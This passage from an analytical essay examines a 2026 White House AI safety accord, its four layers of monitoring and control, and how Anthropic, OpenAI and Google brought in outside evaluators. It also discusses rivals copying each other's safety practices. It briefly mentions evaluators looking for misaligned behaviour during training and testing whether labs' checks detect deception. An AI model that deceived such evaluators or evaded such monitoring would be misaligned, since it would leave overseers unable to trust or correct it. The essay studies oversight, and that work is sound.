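On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
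- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord created no new legal duties. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In 2024, OpenAI had already given a board committee the power to halt releases, so the existence of such a committee after September 2026 is not evidence that the Accord worked.

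The Accord also falls short of what Altman had promised, because it calls for an outside evaluator but does not specify that the evaluator should have the same kind of access as an employee. The table compares what leaders at the three firms endorsed on 12 September with what the firms had done by early December.

| Firm | Endorsed on 12 September | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower progress; evaluators with employee-like access | Evaluators from Accenture, METR and SecureBio; a six-week delay to its newest model |
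| OpenAI | Slower progress; evaluators with employee-like access | A delay to GPT-6.1 Astra; assessments by four outside groups, with limited access |
| Google | The general direction, in a post by Hassabis | Restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon |

Anthropic moved first on evaluators, announcing a partnership with Accenture six days after the essay. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees began working with Anthropic's internal tools in October, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

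OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower than a general inspection. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

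Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

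Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord, without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. The Accord may therefore have given OpenAI an easier standard than the one Altman had accepted.

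Google does not appear to have announced evaluators with employee-like access. It had started a different experiment on 27 August, before Amodei's essay. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes using cryptographically secure environments to make tests of private models more trustworthy. Such tests can show what a model does, but an evaluator inside the company can also see whether managers ignore a warning.

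### Copying between rivals

The "race to the top" that Amodei describes depends on rivals copying Anthropic's responsible practices, partly to compete for recruits. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

If he is right, Anthropic's mission also improves safety practice at the firms used for comparison. The gap between Anthropic and those firms would understate the mission's effect, as in the earlier invented example where the comparison firm reacted to the change.

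The embedded evaluators are the best-documented case of this upward copying. Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and promised to do the same, and OpenAI brought in outside assessors nine weeks later. OpenAI might have sought more outside scrutiny anyway after the attack on Hugging Face, but it took the idea of employee-like access from a competitor and put only part of it into practice.

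Safety frameworks are a less certain case. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Both may have been imitating Anthropic, but governments were also asking for such policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had also helped Anthropic develop its first policy and was promoting the approach to other developers. OpenAI has influenced others too, as when Hugging Face and university researchers copied its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

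METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it finds a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring and uses that knowledge to find a similar one at OpenAI, Anthropic's decision to admit METR will have improved OpenAI's safety practice too, even if the two companies shared nothing directly with each other.

Competition can also lower standards. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and accepts that when Anthropic is ahead, it speeds up the whole field. If rivals test less to keep up with Anthropic, the gap between them and Anthropic would overstate how much good Anthropic's mission does, because Anthropic would have partly caused that gap by speeding up the race.

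The clearest example of an event that worsened safety practice was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which led Google to publish less research and merge its two laboratories to compete. An analyst who compared OpenAI with Google DeepMind in 2023 would therefore make OpenAI look better than it should, because OpenAI's own product had helped push Google towards secrecy and speed.

All three firms have since added provisions on rivals to their safety policies. These provisions make each firm's commitments depend partly on what the others do, though they do not prove that one firm copied another's wording.

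Internal records could help show whether OpenAI copied Anthropic or both firms responded to the same events. If OpenAI was planning in August 2026, before Amodei's essay, to admit outside evaluators, the attack on Hugging Face would be the more likely cause. If the idea first appears in OpenAI's records on 12 September, Anthropic's influence would be much easier to establish.
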